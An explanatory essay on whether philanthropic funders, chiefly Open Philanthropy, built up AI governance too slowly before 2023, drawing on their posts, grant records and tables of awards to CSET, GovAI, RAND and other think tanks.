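# How funders have judged the pace of AI governance grantmaking before 2023

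## Who funded AI governance before 2023, and what "too slow" can mean

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Before 2023, few grantmakers were interested in the risk that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. A handful of private donors, above all Open Philanthropy, paid for most of the work on governing that risk. Then ChatGPT made AI widely discussed, governments held summits and issued orders, and people working on AI governance began to ask whether the donors had built up the field too slowly.

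People who judge whether funders were "too slow" often mean different things by the phrase. Some mean that the budget was too small, others that too few staff were reading applications, and others that the money went to universities rather than lobbyists. AI governance is also loosely defined. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a 2020 post, Muehlhauser, the head of Open Philanthropy's governance programme, included both research into what good governance would look like and "practice and influence", the work of getting companies and governments to adopt it. That definition excludes technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended. But many of the grants Muehlhauser listed also paid for the grantee's other work, so any total for governance alone depends on someone's judgement about how to split them.

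### The funders

Open Philanthropy began as a project inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator, became independent in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It recommends grants of other people's money, most of which comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Meta, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Writing as Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger (2024) noted in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the two donors ultimately control where their money goes. A complaint that Open Philanthropy moved slowly may therefore concern its staff's recommendations or the donors' budget. It began making AI grants in 2015. Berger and Oehlsen recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few other philanthropists were working in the field then.

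The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit founded in 2014, has both received and made grants. In January 2015 it held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that the institute picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. Most of the projects she singled out were technical, but she also listed a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy and a study of human control over autonomous weapons. In 2021 the institute announced a second large programme, worth $25 million over several years, to reduce existential risk, a wider category than AI. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, reported that the money came from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin.

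The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) put its spending for 2020 at $1.4 million. The fund pooled donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and specialised in small grants to individuals and young projects. According to *Closing the LTFF*, a manager's account of why the fund is now shutting down, it started in 2017 and relied largely on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations rather than making grants.

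Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, has given mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects and evaluates applications, and donors then decide what to pay for. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from Tallinn, routed through another charity. Its early governance grantees included the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford, and The Future Society, a policy nonprofit. In 2020 Tallinn made a public five-year giving pledge, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that he completed it.

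The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months. Its money came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and it planned to support several areas, including safe AI development. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the fund promised at least $100 million in its first year and said $1 billion was possible in principle. It made about $100 million in grants, according to *Future Fund*, an entry on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism community. Only some of that went to AI, and a smaller amount went to AI governance.

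The same money sometimes passed through more than one of these funders. Open Philanthropy's 2015 grant went to the Future of Life Institute, which passed it on to research teams. The Long-Term Future Fund applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1–1.5 million in 2021, and the latter's grant list for that year shows about $2.1 million for it, all from Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year, so a good part of its grants may have been Tallinn's money. Adding the funders' totals together therefore counts some dollars twice and overstates how many independent donors could approve a proposal.

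### From the first grants to the policy debates of 2023

- March 2015: Open Philanthropy names AI a priority within its work on global catastrophic risks, a portfolio that it called "longtermist" until 2023 and that also covers biosecurity.
- August 2015: it awards $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's research competition, a grant recorded in Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*.
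- February 2022: the FTX Future Fund opens.
- During 2022: Open Philanthropy's available assets fall by roughly half, in large part because the price of Meta shares drops. OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- November 2022: FTX collapses and the Future Fund shuts. Open Philanthropy pauses most new commitments in its catastrophic-risk programmes while it works out how selective to be.
- 30 January 2023: Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, announces the end of the pause as co-chief executive. In practice it had stopped applying about a month earlier.
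- During 2023: the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, publishes a statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. Britain hosts an AI Safety Summit, and the White House issues an executive order on AI.

The pause was short, and time-sensitive grants could still go ahead. It matters here mainly for its timing, because governance money became scarcer just before governments started asking for governance expertise. The causes were a fraud and a fall in a share price, and neither had to do with anyone's judgment of how fast the field should grow. Open Philanthropy did not make up the difference at once. Berger described its 2023 expansion as more about staff than grants. A grantee who remembers 2023 as a lean year may be remembering the effects of FTX's collapse, and a comparison of spending before and after that year has to account for them too.

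### Four complaints in one phrase

In its simplest sense, "too slow" means that funders gave too little money. Suppose a fund receives twelve strong proposals in January, has money for three, and rejects the other nine. A larger budget would fix this, as would a lower funding bar, meaning the lowest expected cost-effectiveness at which a funder will make a grant. The evidence for this kind of slowness would be good proposals that went unfunded. Something close to this happened in 2015. By its own account, Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications to the Future of Life Institute's competition, concluded that the available $6 million would leave out promising projects, and responded with the $1.2 million grant. This complaint is harder to sustain for later years, because Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that a shortage of good opportunities had mostly limited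 the portfolio's spending. A critic who accepts that has to argue that the funder should have created the opportunities, which takes people more than money.

"Too slow" can also mean a shortage of grant staff. If a foundation has millions in the bank but its only AI officer leaves a sound application unread from March until October, doubling the budget would not help that applicant. Staff shortages are also hard to notice, because a team with no time to look for projects will truthfully report that it sees few. Berger has said that Open Philanthropy hired too slowly for its catastrophic-risk work, at a time when its grants in that area were growing several times faster than its staff. His regret about hiring therefore doesn't show that he regrets how much it granted. More reviewers may not always be the remedy, either. *Closing the LTFF* expresses doubt that evaluator hours are the main obstacle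 to spending the much larger sums now on their way into AI safety, and puts more weight on the field's ability to notice important considerations that others have missed. That view is about the present, but it also bears on the past, since a bigger staff in 2019 might only have approved more of the same kinds of grants.

A funder can also spend enough money, early enough, on the wrong kind of grantee. Suppose a foundation gives a university $2 million to study the licensing of AI models and nothing to anyone who would take the findings to a legislator. Calling this foundation "slow" means it was late to change its mix of grants, though it may have spent enough in total. Open Philanthropy's early grants did lean towards research. Berger and Oehlsen describe a focus on academic research, on institutions that could investigate policy responses, and on training people for careers in the field,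 which they attribute to deep uncertainty about which policies would help. Whether this focus was a mistake depends on how much anyone could have known about good policy at the time, since advocates need a policy to promote and campaigning for a harmful law is worse than not campaigning.

The last complaint is about preparation for sudden demand. For example, a minister might ask for a draft AI bill within a month when none of the experts whom donors have supported for years has ever drafted one. Steady growth in grants doesn't prevent this if all of the growth goes into work with a five-year horizon. Money spent on preparation can look wasted until somebody needs the work. Berger answers that many grantees had worked on AI for years and were "well-prepared" when the debate arrived, and he thinks policymakers would otherwise have acted more slowly. He is a funder judging his own investments,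 and nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 if Open Philanthropy had stayed out. Still, the events he cites did involve its grantees, which counts against the strongest version of the complaint, that the field had nobody to send.

Donors, as well as ministers, can create sudden demand. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, proposes to build the field's "absorptive capacity", the amount of money it can use well, before an expected surge in donations. The same test applies to the years before 2023. Could the organisations of that time have used twice the money well? If not, who should have been building ones that could?

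### Good decisions and good outcomes

All of these complaints were made after people knew how 2023 went. Whether a decision was reasonable depends on what the decision-maker knew, or could have found out with a sensible amount of effort. Its outcome also depends on luck. Driving drunk is a bad decision even if the driver gets home safely, and a sober driver who is hit by a lorry at a green light hasn't made one.

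Suppose, using invented figures, that in 2018 a funder could pay $1 million to keep a team of legislative drafters ready for five years. The funder values the team's work at $5 million if politicians come to want AI laws in that time, and at nothing if they don't. If the chance of such a surge in demand is 10%, the expected value is $500,000 and the funder should refuse. If the chance is 40%, the expected value is $2 million and refusing is a mistake. The surge could happen in either case, so its arrival alone doesn't show whether the funder was wrong to refuse. The disagreement is about whether a well-informed person in 2018 should have put the chance above 20%, the point at which the expected value equals the cost.

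Hindsight makes that number very hard to recover. People remember the signs that pointed to what happened and forget those that pointed elsewhere, whether towards another decade of political indifference or towards early regulation that backfired. For example, in 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at 10% or more within twenty years. Berger and Oehlsen remember that this felt very bold, but they now count it among views that look accurate or even conservative. That forecast was about technology, not public interest. Berger says that Open Philanthropy was surprised by the degree of public interest in AI but not by its technical progress, and public interest is what matters to a funder deciding whether to keep legislative drafters on hand.

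Two cases from outside AI governance show Berger trying to judge decisions separately from their outcomes. The first is lead poisoning in poorer countries, which Open Philanthropy had considered as a cause since 2019. It received a commissioned report in 2021, then took another two and a half years to start work in earnest, making three grants in the meantime. Berger wrote that each postponement seemed reasonable on its own but that together they made a long delay, which he called a mistake. He was faulting the decisions themselves, because he thinks the staff had enough information to act sooner. One could criticize AI governance funding in the same way, as a series of defensible refusals that added up to a bad policy of waiting, but Berger did not.

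The other case is Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford that Open Philanthropy helped to buy while FTX was promising large sums to the same community. After FTX collapsed, the grant no longer met the funding bar. Berger did not count that as an error. He reasoned that if a funder's past grants all still look good after its expected funding halves, it had been spending too cautiously. He did regret failing to see how a purchase that people could mock as a castle would damage others' reputations.

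Open Philanthropy's decision to fund the Abbey was influenced by its forecast that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars, which proved badly wrong. By default, Open Philanthropy assumes that the benefit from a field grows with the logarithm of the money in it, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total. If the expected total falls by half, the next dollar does twice as much good. The forecast therefore made extra money look less valuable than it was, and Berger says that the apparent abundance lowered Open Philanthropy's own bar for funding. He admits that the forecast was very wrong "in hindsight", but that doesn't settle whether it was reasonable when the staff made it.

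A record from the time is the best protection against hindsight, and Open Philanthropy's account of its 2015 grant is one. It gives the reasons for the grant alongside the doubts, including that the research might prove useless and that attention to AI risk might lead to counterproductive regulation. Future of Life Institute staff reviewed the text before publication, so it may be gentler than the private view. Open Philanthropy's staff still criticized the competition for moving too fast. They thought that a less compressed schedule and more advance planning would have served applicants better, and they suspected that poorly explained pressure to keep budgets small had led some strong teams at leading institutions to withdraw.

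## What funders said at the time about the pace of their grants

Open Philanthropy expected its work on AI to start slowly. When it made AI a major priority in 2016, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described the commitment as mainly one of senior staff time, which he considered scarcer than money. He saw few "shovel-ready" grants (ones that staff could investigate and recommend quickly) and warned that grantmaking might take a long time to reach large sums. By default he preferred causes with many such grants, but he made an exception for AI because the stakes seemed high enough and he hoped that early work by staff would lead to better grants later.

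Karnofsky also worried that hasty spending on policy could do harm. He thought the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did a lot of good, so regulating them would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, for instance by driving research underground or abroad. If Open Philanthropy paid people to think and talk about the misuse of AI, they would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which could bring bad rules sooner. But he didn't think all policy work should wait, because he saw premature regulation as already a risk. He was interested in funding institutions that could analyse whether and when governments should intervene, even if for the foreseeable future they only argued against it.

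### Policies that might do harm

Four years later Muehlhauser explained that the governance programme aimed to raise the odds of good outcomes from transformative AI, especially by reducing the risk of catastrophe, and that grantees did not have to share that motive. As an example of success, he described a task force on nuclear proliferation that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded as the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Ash Carter and his co-authors wrote a report for it on the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped to draft, to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads.

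Muehlhauser used the story only to show how much technology governance can achieve. It is also a case of foundations having experts ready when legislators needed them. But those experts had the advantage of a fairly clear goal, since fewer loose warheads meant less danger.

He did not think AI policy offered such clear aims. A grantmaker usually funds progress towards an "intermediate goal", something more concrete than a good future, such as a new law. Muehlhauser thought tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, but might also increase it by giving an advantage to developers in countries with lower safety standards and a less cooperative approach to technology. He had the same doubt about speeding up AI in general, since faster growth could calm politics but would leave less time to prepare. He called this "sign uncertainty" because the funder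 does not know whether success would have a positive or negative effect.

His arithmetic shows why possible harm matters more than ordinary doubt about whether a grant will work. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of creating 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing has an expected value of 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and the chance of doing nothing drops to 40%, its expected value falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each, even though it is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm. A funder willing to pay up to, say, $30,000 per unit would make the first grant but not the second. Open Philanthropy was willing to back many projects that achieved nothing in the hope of a few large successes, but it could accept far fewer that did harm.

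Muehlhauser faced this problem more often in governance than in grants to machine learning researchers. In 2020 he had no concrete list of goals worth pursuing, because his team's expectations were still changing. The programme therefore put much of its money into research on which goals would help, into scholarships and career advice, and into training for officials. It also backed a few goals that seemed safe, such as better methods for gaining high confidence in advanced AI systems. Muehlhauser listed outside work that he thought had helped, including the Wilson Center's seminars on AI for congressional staff, but he presumed that each item had improved the odds only very slightly. He said little about pace, except that annual spending fluctuated greatly with the staff time available and the opportunities staff happened to find.

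### Three bottlenecks

Muehlhauser (2021), who headed the programme, was more direct in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, written before the surge in attention. He wrote that since about 2015 Open Philanthropy had struggled to find governance grants with a high enough return to let it move money "as quickly as we'd like to". He blamed the slow pace on a shortage of good things to fund rather than calling it a mistake, and he named three causes.

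One constraint was that few people shared the programme's aims. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority, and Muehlhauser estimated that only a few thousand people held it as their main concern. He based this on a figure of about 6,500 active effective altruists and a survey in which 40% of respondents put the long-term future first. For comparison, he put the number of vegetarians in the United States alone at about 3.3 million. The number of longtermists with the skills and interest to work on AI governance was smaller still. Open Philanthropy did not insist on shared beliefs, and the vast majority of its governance grants went to people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism. But this widened the pool less than one might expect, because a funder has to be confident that people with other motives are pursuing something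 that also serves its own purpose.

The next bottleneck was that Muehlhauser lacked that confidence. He lacked what he called "strategic clarity", or knowledge of which policy goals would make good outcomes more likely if reached. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with others who had worked in the field for years, and found very little consensus. They disagreed about whether faster AI progress made an existential catastrophe more or less likely, and about how such a catastrophe would probably happen. Consensus might have declined over the previous few years, partly because more people had joined the discussion. Open Philanthropy did not require experts to agree before spending heavily, but he took the disagreement as a sign that the questions were unresolved.

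Others in the field had been making this argument for years. Flynn (2017) made a version of it to potential recruits in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, while he managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He thought it was unclear, for example, whether a country should want a national AI laboratory or whether developers should face strict liability for accidents, and that most concrete policy work had to wait until researchers had "disentangled" the underlying questions. He considered acting early dangerous because a law is hard to replace with its opposite. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser commented on drafts, although Flynn cautioned against reading that as endorsement. He has since marked the post as no longer endorsed.

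Muehlhauser's remaining bottleneck was that research to reduce this ignorance is hard to commission. Someone who does not approach AI from a longtermist perspective will often tackle a question from a different angle and produce an answer that is sound but of little use for choosing goals. A funder can hire almost any competent economist to measure the effect of a tariff, but by his account, finding out whether licensing AI models would make human extinction less likely took more than competence in policy analysis. He also saw a danger in circulating the findings in a minority of cases.

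These obstacles reinforced one another. Open Philanthropy could have funded research to learn which goals to choose, but there were too few longtermists to do it. Without knowing which goals to give other people, it could not make up for the shortage by funding them instead.

Muehlhauser recommended a way out of this circle, though he addressed it to people planning careers rather than to donors. He advised them to choose work that taught them about their own abilities and built their skills, and to earn credibility over years of service in government or industry. They could then help during what he called an "AI crunch time", a period when people make the decisions that matter most. He guessed that such a period, if it came before 2100, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. He said longtermists could also help other longtermists enter the field, and pointed readers to Open Philanthropy's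 technology policy fellowship. He was less encouraging about strategy research, which several people, himself included, had tried without clearly making much progress. He suggested that in most cases newcomers first gain experience in a government or a leading AI company.

A commenter on the post disagreed about the research, having asked people at several leading organisations about gaps and heard repeatedly that nobody was working out which policies to pursue. The usual first steps, such as a published list of plausible goals, scenario planning or tabletop exercises, also seemed to be missing. The commenter had not found it hard to identify reasonable goals. One was to equip the people in charge of AI policy to make good decisions when the time came, which could mean, for example, clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy software. Muehlhauser replied that a fair amount of such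 work existed but was not public, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. He added that even the goal of better-informed government lacked consensus, in some cases because critics thought it harmless but unlikely to be decisive. Outsiders could not read the work to check his reply.

Open Philanthropy eventually commissioned something close to what the commenter wanted. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 229 people with knowledge of the field how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and 107 answered. It published the results in March 2023 as *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In a comment on the post, a co-author regretted that Rethink Priorities had run the survey before ChatGPT and later events opened "various policy windows", and thought that readers might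 notice odd omissions.

### Twelve ideas in April 2023

A month later, Muehlhauser published policy goals of his own in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023). He quoted his earlier statement about how hard it was to know which goals to pursue, and added that "much has changed since then". He now thought that the US government should require a licence to develop "frontier" models, those with highly general capabilities above some threshold. Developers should have to put such models through strict safety tests, some run by an independent auditor. He wanted large computing clusters to have a power cutoff that did not depend on a network, so that someone could shut them down in an emergency. As far as he knew, most data centres had no such cutoff. He also proposed clearer liability for developers, a subject on which Flynn had thought it too early to take a position.

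Muehlhauser wrote that the opinions in the list were his own, not those of Open Philanthropy or the AI company Anthropic, where he was an unpaid board member with no shares. He said that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do more harm than good. To his knowledge, nobody had worked one out in enough detail to implement immediately. He said he was publishing the post because many people had been asking him for ideas, and that it was not meant to convince anyone.

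He also reported a reversal within a year that illustrates sign uncertainty about as well as his arithmetic does. In 2022 he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip manufacturing and AI research. By April 2023 he weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they might bring powerful AI sooner, though he allowed that further analysis could change his mind again. A funder that had paid for a campaign for those subsidies in early 2022 would have spent a year pushing for something that its own expert had come to think harmful.

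He did not explain exactly what had changed. The strategic questions may have become clearer. His proposals were narrower than the "tighter regulation" he had puzzled over in 2020, since most applied only to the largest models and the chips used to train them. The United States had also restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, which was relevant to the worry that regulation at home would help less careful developers abroad. He thought those controls might be a necessary complement to some of his ideas. He may instead have decided that tentative answers were better than none, because policymakers and colleagues wanted answers. If so, he could have offered tentative ideas earlier, though fewer people would have been asking.

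In spring 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported overwhelming support for practices such as outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities among 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. This was easier to agree on than the questions on which Muehlhauser had found so little consensus in 2021, because people who favour audits can still disagree about whether slower AI progress would be safer. Outside the field the reception was mixed. The economist Tyler Cowen reproduced the list in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) and objected strongly to the proposal for security features in chips, which he saw as total surveillance of computers that would push activity underground and damage the reputation of effective altruism. In 2016, Karnofsky had raised much the same worry about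 driving research underground.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to spend

The posts of 2016, 2020 and 2021 were written at the time, so Muehlhauser could not have invented the argument from strategic clarity afterwards to excuse a slow start. But the posts of 2021 and 2023 give one officer's personal views, and in all the posts the people explaining the pace were also setting it. The posts don't test the explanation, for which one would want to know how many proposals staff turned down, how far each fell short, and how hard staff had looked for others. Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy was still working out its funding bar for longtermist grants and had published little about it, so a reader in 2021 could not tell how good a grant had to be to count as "high-ROI".

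In 2020 he listed staff time among the things that determined how much the programme spent each year, but in 2021 he did not include it among his three bottlenecks. This matters because a team too busy to search for opportunities will also report few of them, and in that case more hiring would have helped.

Even if Muehlhauser was right about all three bottlenecks, it doesn't follow that Open Philanthropy should have waited. Strategic uncertainty is a good reason not to campaign for a particular law, but it is also a reason to spend more on research. Suppose a study could show in advance whether the $1 million grant in his example would do harm. The funder would cancel the grant in the 20% of cases where it would, and could expect 40 units of benefit for an average outlay of $800,000. If the study cost $200,000, the funder would get one unit per $25,000, twice as much for its money as it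 would get without the study. No real study is that reliable, and in Muehlhauser's experience research on these questions had produced only small gains in clarity. He also expected some of the clarity to come from watching events, which costs a funder nothing. If people learn more from events than from research, patience about policy goals looks sensible, and his change of mind about subsidies is some evidence for it.

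The shortage of people is different, because waiting does not produce experienced staff. A funder that thinks it has too few suitable grantees has a reason to start funding fellowships, scholarships and junior posts early. Open Philanthropy accepted this in principle and funded many kinds of training, so the dispute is about how much it should have funded. But there were limits to what extra money could have done. Flynn reported in 2017 that even very talented people would mostly struggle to contribute directly. He blamed mainly the unresolved strategic questions, and to a lesser extent the field's small organisations, which had too few managers to absorb many newcomers. Scholarships alone would have added to the number of people waiting for a role. Also paying for managers and new institutions would have made room for some of them, though that is slower and takes more of a grantmaker's time.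 On Flynn's account, most concrete policy work would still have had to wait for the research.

Flynn thought people should prepare even while the policy agenda was stalled. He warned that the field might need to mobilise large numbers of skilled people within a very narrow window, and he wanted them in influential positions before anyone knew what they would be asking for. Such positions are hard to reach at short notice. Someone who joined a policy fellowship in autumn 2021 had about a year of experience when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

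## What the grant records from 2015 to 2023 show

Open Philanthropy files its governance and technical safety grants under one heading, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so calculating a total for governance means going through them grant by grant. The best guide is a list of 37 grants from 2015 onwards that Muehlhauser attached to his 2020 post. He guessed that governance accounted for more than 90% of the money in 22 grants, between 35% and 90% in 4, and less than 35% in 11. He chose these cutoffs for convenience and said that the guesses played no official role in budgeting.

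The table below counts the grants that Muehlhauser put in the top band. His list stops in 2020. For later years, the table counts a grant from the AI programme if its title or description mentions policy, governance or standards, or if the recipient is a policy think tank. Each grant counts in full in the year of the award, even if the recipient had several years to spend it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has its own column.

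| Year | Grants with known amounts | Total | Total without CSET | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | none | – | – | No grant in the top band |
| 2016 | 0 of 1 | unknown | unknown | George Mason University |
| 2017 | 1 of 3 | $299,320 | $299,320 | UCLA; Center for a New American Security |
| 2018 | 2 of 3 | $829,770 | $829,770 | Center for a New American Security |
| 2019 | 1 of 1 | $55,000,000 | $0 | None |
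| 2020 | 6 of 14 | $1,486,825 | $1,486,825 | Eight grants, including scholarships and one to MIT |
| 2021 | 6 | $50,150,001 | $3,230,001 | No full list to check against |
| 2022 | 8 | $11,109,661 | $11,109,661 | Leaves out a $13.3 million grant to MIT, discussed below |
| 2023 | 3 | $19,000,000 | $19,000,000 | Covers only GovAI and the RAND Corporation |

By the end of 2022, CSET had received $101.9 million of the $118.9 million in the table, or 86%, so the total mostly reflects its grants. With CSET included, governance funding seems to rise sharply in 2019, fall sharply in 2020 and rise sharply again in 2021. The known grants to other recipients grow from less than $1 million in 2018 to about $11 million in 2022.

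The number of grants is a better guide to the early years than the amounts, because Muehlhauser's list is complete but some amounts are missing. The list includes no top-band grants from 2015, one from 2016, three each from 2017 and 2018, one from 2019 and fourteen from 2020. By that measure, the programme only became busy five years after Open Philanthropy's first AI grant. The 2020 grants with known amounts were small, averaging about $248,000.

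The counting rule leaves out grants that paid for governance along with other things, including a very large one. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. Muehlhauser guessed that between 35% and 90% of that grant supported governance, which would be $10.5 million to $27 million. Even the low figure is far more than all the other known governance money before 2019. A critic who accepts his guess can't say that Open Philanthropy spent almost nothing on governance in those years, but may still doubt that funding an AI developer built the expertise governments wanted in 2023. The grants in his bottom band make less difference to the total. For example, 35% of the 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute's research competition is about $415,000.

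### The Georgetown think tank

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy made the grant that launched CSET. It was for $55 million over five years, according to Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Muehlhauser (2019) announced it on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Jason Matheny, the centre's first director, had run IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency. He and his staff planned to give government and the press nonpartisan technical analysis of new technologies, starting with AI and security.

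In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy predicted more frequent demands for government action if AI research kept advancing quickly. Funding decisions or regulation could then do a lot of good or harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee, so it thought good information and advice "could be key". It also worried that national security and foreign policy officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents.

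Open Philanthropy made its largest governance grant four years before the surge of 2023, partly because it expected officials to need help. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it did nothing to prepare for sudden demand. A critic could still argue that it prepared for the wrong questions. CSET initially focused on national security, while many of the ideas circulating in 2023, including most of Muehlhauser's twelve, were about how to license, test and contain the most capable models.

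CSET received two more grants in 2021. Good Ventures lists $8 million for general support in January, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records $38,920,000 over three years. Together with the earlier funding, these grants total $101,920,000. An article on CSET's website put the August grant at $42 million and reported that it would sustain the centre through 2025. The $3 million difference has no obvious explanation, but on either figure the total passes $100 million, as CSET announced at the time. Other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation, a large California philanthropy, awarded $2 million over two years in November 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity (*Georgetown University*).

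The date of an award is a poor guide to when the money was spent. Open Philanthropy's governance awards fell by 97% between 2019 and 2020, but CSET was still hiring and publishing in 2020 with money awarded the year before. If CSET spent its $101.9 million evenly from 2019 to 2025, it spent about $14.6 million a year. The known total for 2020 would then be about $16 million instead of $1.5 million, and the total for 2022 would be nearly $26 million. Actual spending was surely less even, since a new organisation takes time to hire, but an even spread is closer to the truth than the two spikes in awards.

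Much of the money also followed Matheny, who left CSET for the White House and later became president of RAND, a large policy research organisation. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, and he used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* says the funder's staff had been impressed by his earlier work, including at CSET. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October, again at his discretion. He divided it among the training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China, so only some of it was for AI governance.

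Matheny led CSET when it received its first two grants and RAND when it received both gifts. Those four awards total $79 million, or 57% of the money in the table. Backing a leader it already trusted let Open Philanthropy move large sums with few staff, which fits Karnofsky's view in 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer than money. It also made the programme's size depend heavily on whether such a leader was available.

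### The smaller grantees

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, grew out of the work of the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale, totaling $299,320, which paid for two research assistants, travel, conferences and Dafoe's move to Oxford. In 2018 it recommended £323,646, then about $430,000, to Oxford for the same research. GovAI itself received $450,000 in 2020 and $50,532 in 2022 for a workshop on computing power, according to Open Philanthropy. It also received a two-year grant of $2,537,600 in December 2021, which Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building* describes as support both for research and for a "talent pipeline" of people who wanted to enter the field.

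GovAI had received about $3.8 million by the end of 2022, counting Dafoe's early grants. It was one of the few groups whose main subject was the long-term governance of advanced AI, and CSET received 27 times as much. GovAI also drew on general grants to its host at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, but Muehlhauser put those in his bottom band and didn't break them down.

The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, waited longer for a large grant. Open Philanthropy first supported work there by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, in 2017 and 2018. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists two awards to the think tank in October 2020, for $116,744 and $24,350. The smaller was a planning grant from Open Philanthropy for staff to explore possible AI governance projects. The database also lists $101,187 in September 2021 for work on the risks of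 militarised AI. In July 2022, 21 months after the planning grant, Open Philanthropy awarded the think tank $4,816,710, about twenty times the sum of those three grants. The timing is consistent with either a cautious funder that tests its grantees with small sums or an understaffed one.

Grants to the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, also started small. In 2018 Good Ventures recorded $400,000 over two years for a seminar series on AI policy, partly to "raise the salience" of the subject among policymakers and partly to find and support influential thinkers. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* gives the same reasons for another $368,440. When Open Philanthropy added $496,540 in June 2020, it no longer mentioned raising the subject's profile and instead hoped to inform discussions and decisions, perhaps because officials needed less persuading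 by then that AI mattered. The Wilson Center then ran a pilot training programme for $291,214, a figure from Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program*, which copies the funder's description. In January 2022 it received $2,023,322 to continue the training.

The programme also expanded into other areas that year. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded $2,728,319 to Rethink Priorities for AI governance research and $444,000 to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, for policy analysis. Good Ventures lists a further $597,717 that month for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. All but $239,061 of the $11.1 million in the table for 2022 was awarded before ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so the public interest that followed cannot have caused the growth.

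Berger said the longtermist portfolio as a whole grew in 2022 because its fields had matured enough over the previous few years to make good use of more money. The governance grants fit that explanation, since several recipients had already done smaller projects for Open Philanthropy. The $11.1 million in governance grants was still less than 2% of Open Philanthropy's 2022 giving, which Berger put at more than $650 million across all causes.

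### Research, training and advocacy

The next table sorts the same grants by their main purpose. Some served more than one, so the rows are approximate.

| Kind of work | To the end of 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $101,920,000 | – |
| Other think tanks and research organisations | $8,910,310 | $3,000,000 |
| Wilson Center seminars and training | $3,579,516 | – |
| Field building and fellowships | $2,776,661 | – |
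| University research | $1,179,090 | – |
| Safety standards | $510,000 | – |
| RAND, research and training together | – | $16,000,000 |
| Placements in government | none identified | none identified |
| Advocacy | none identified | none identified |

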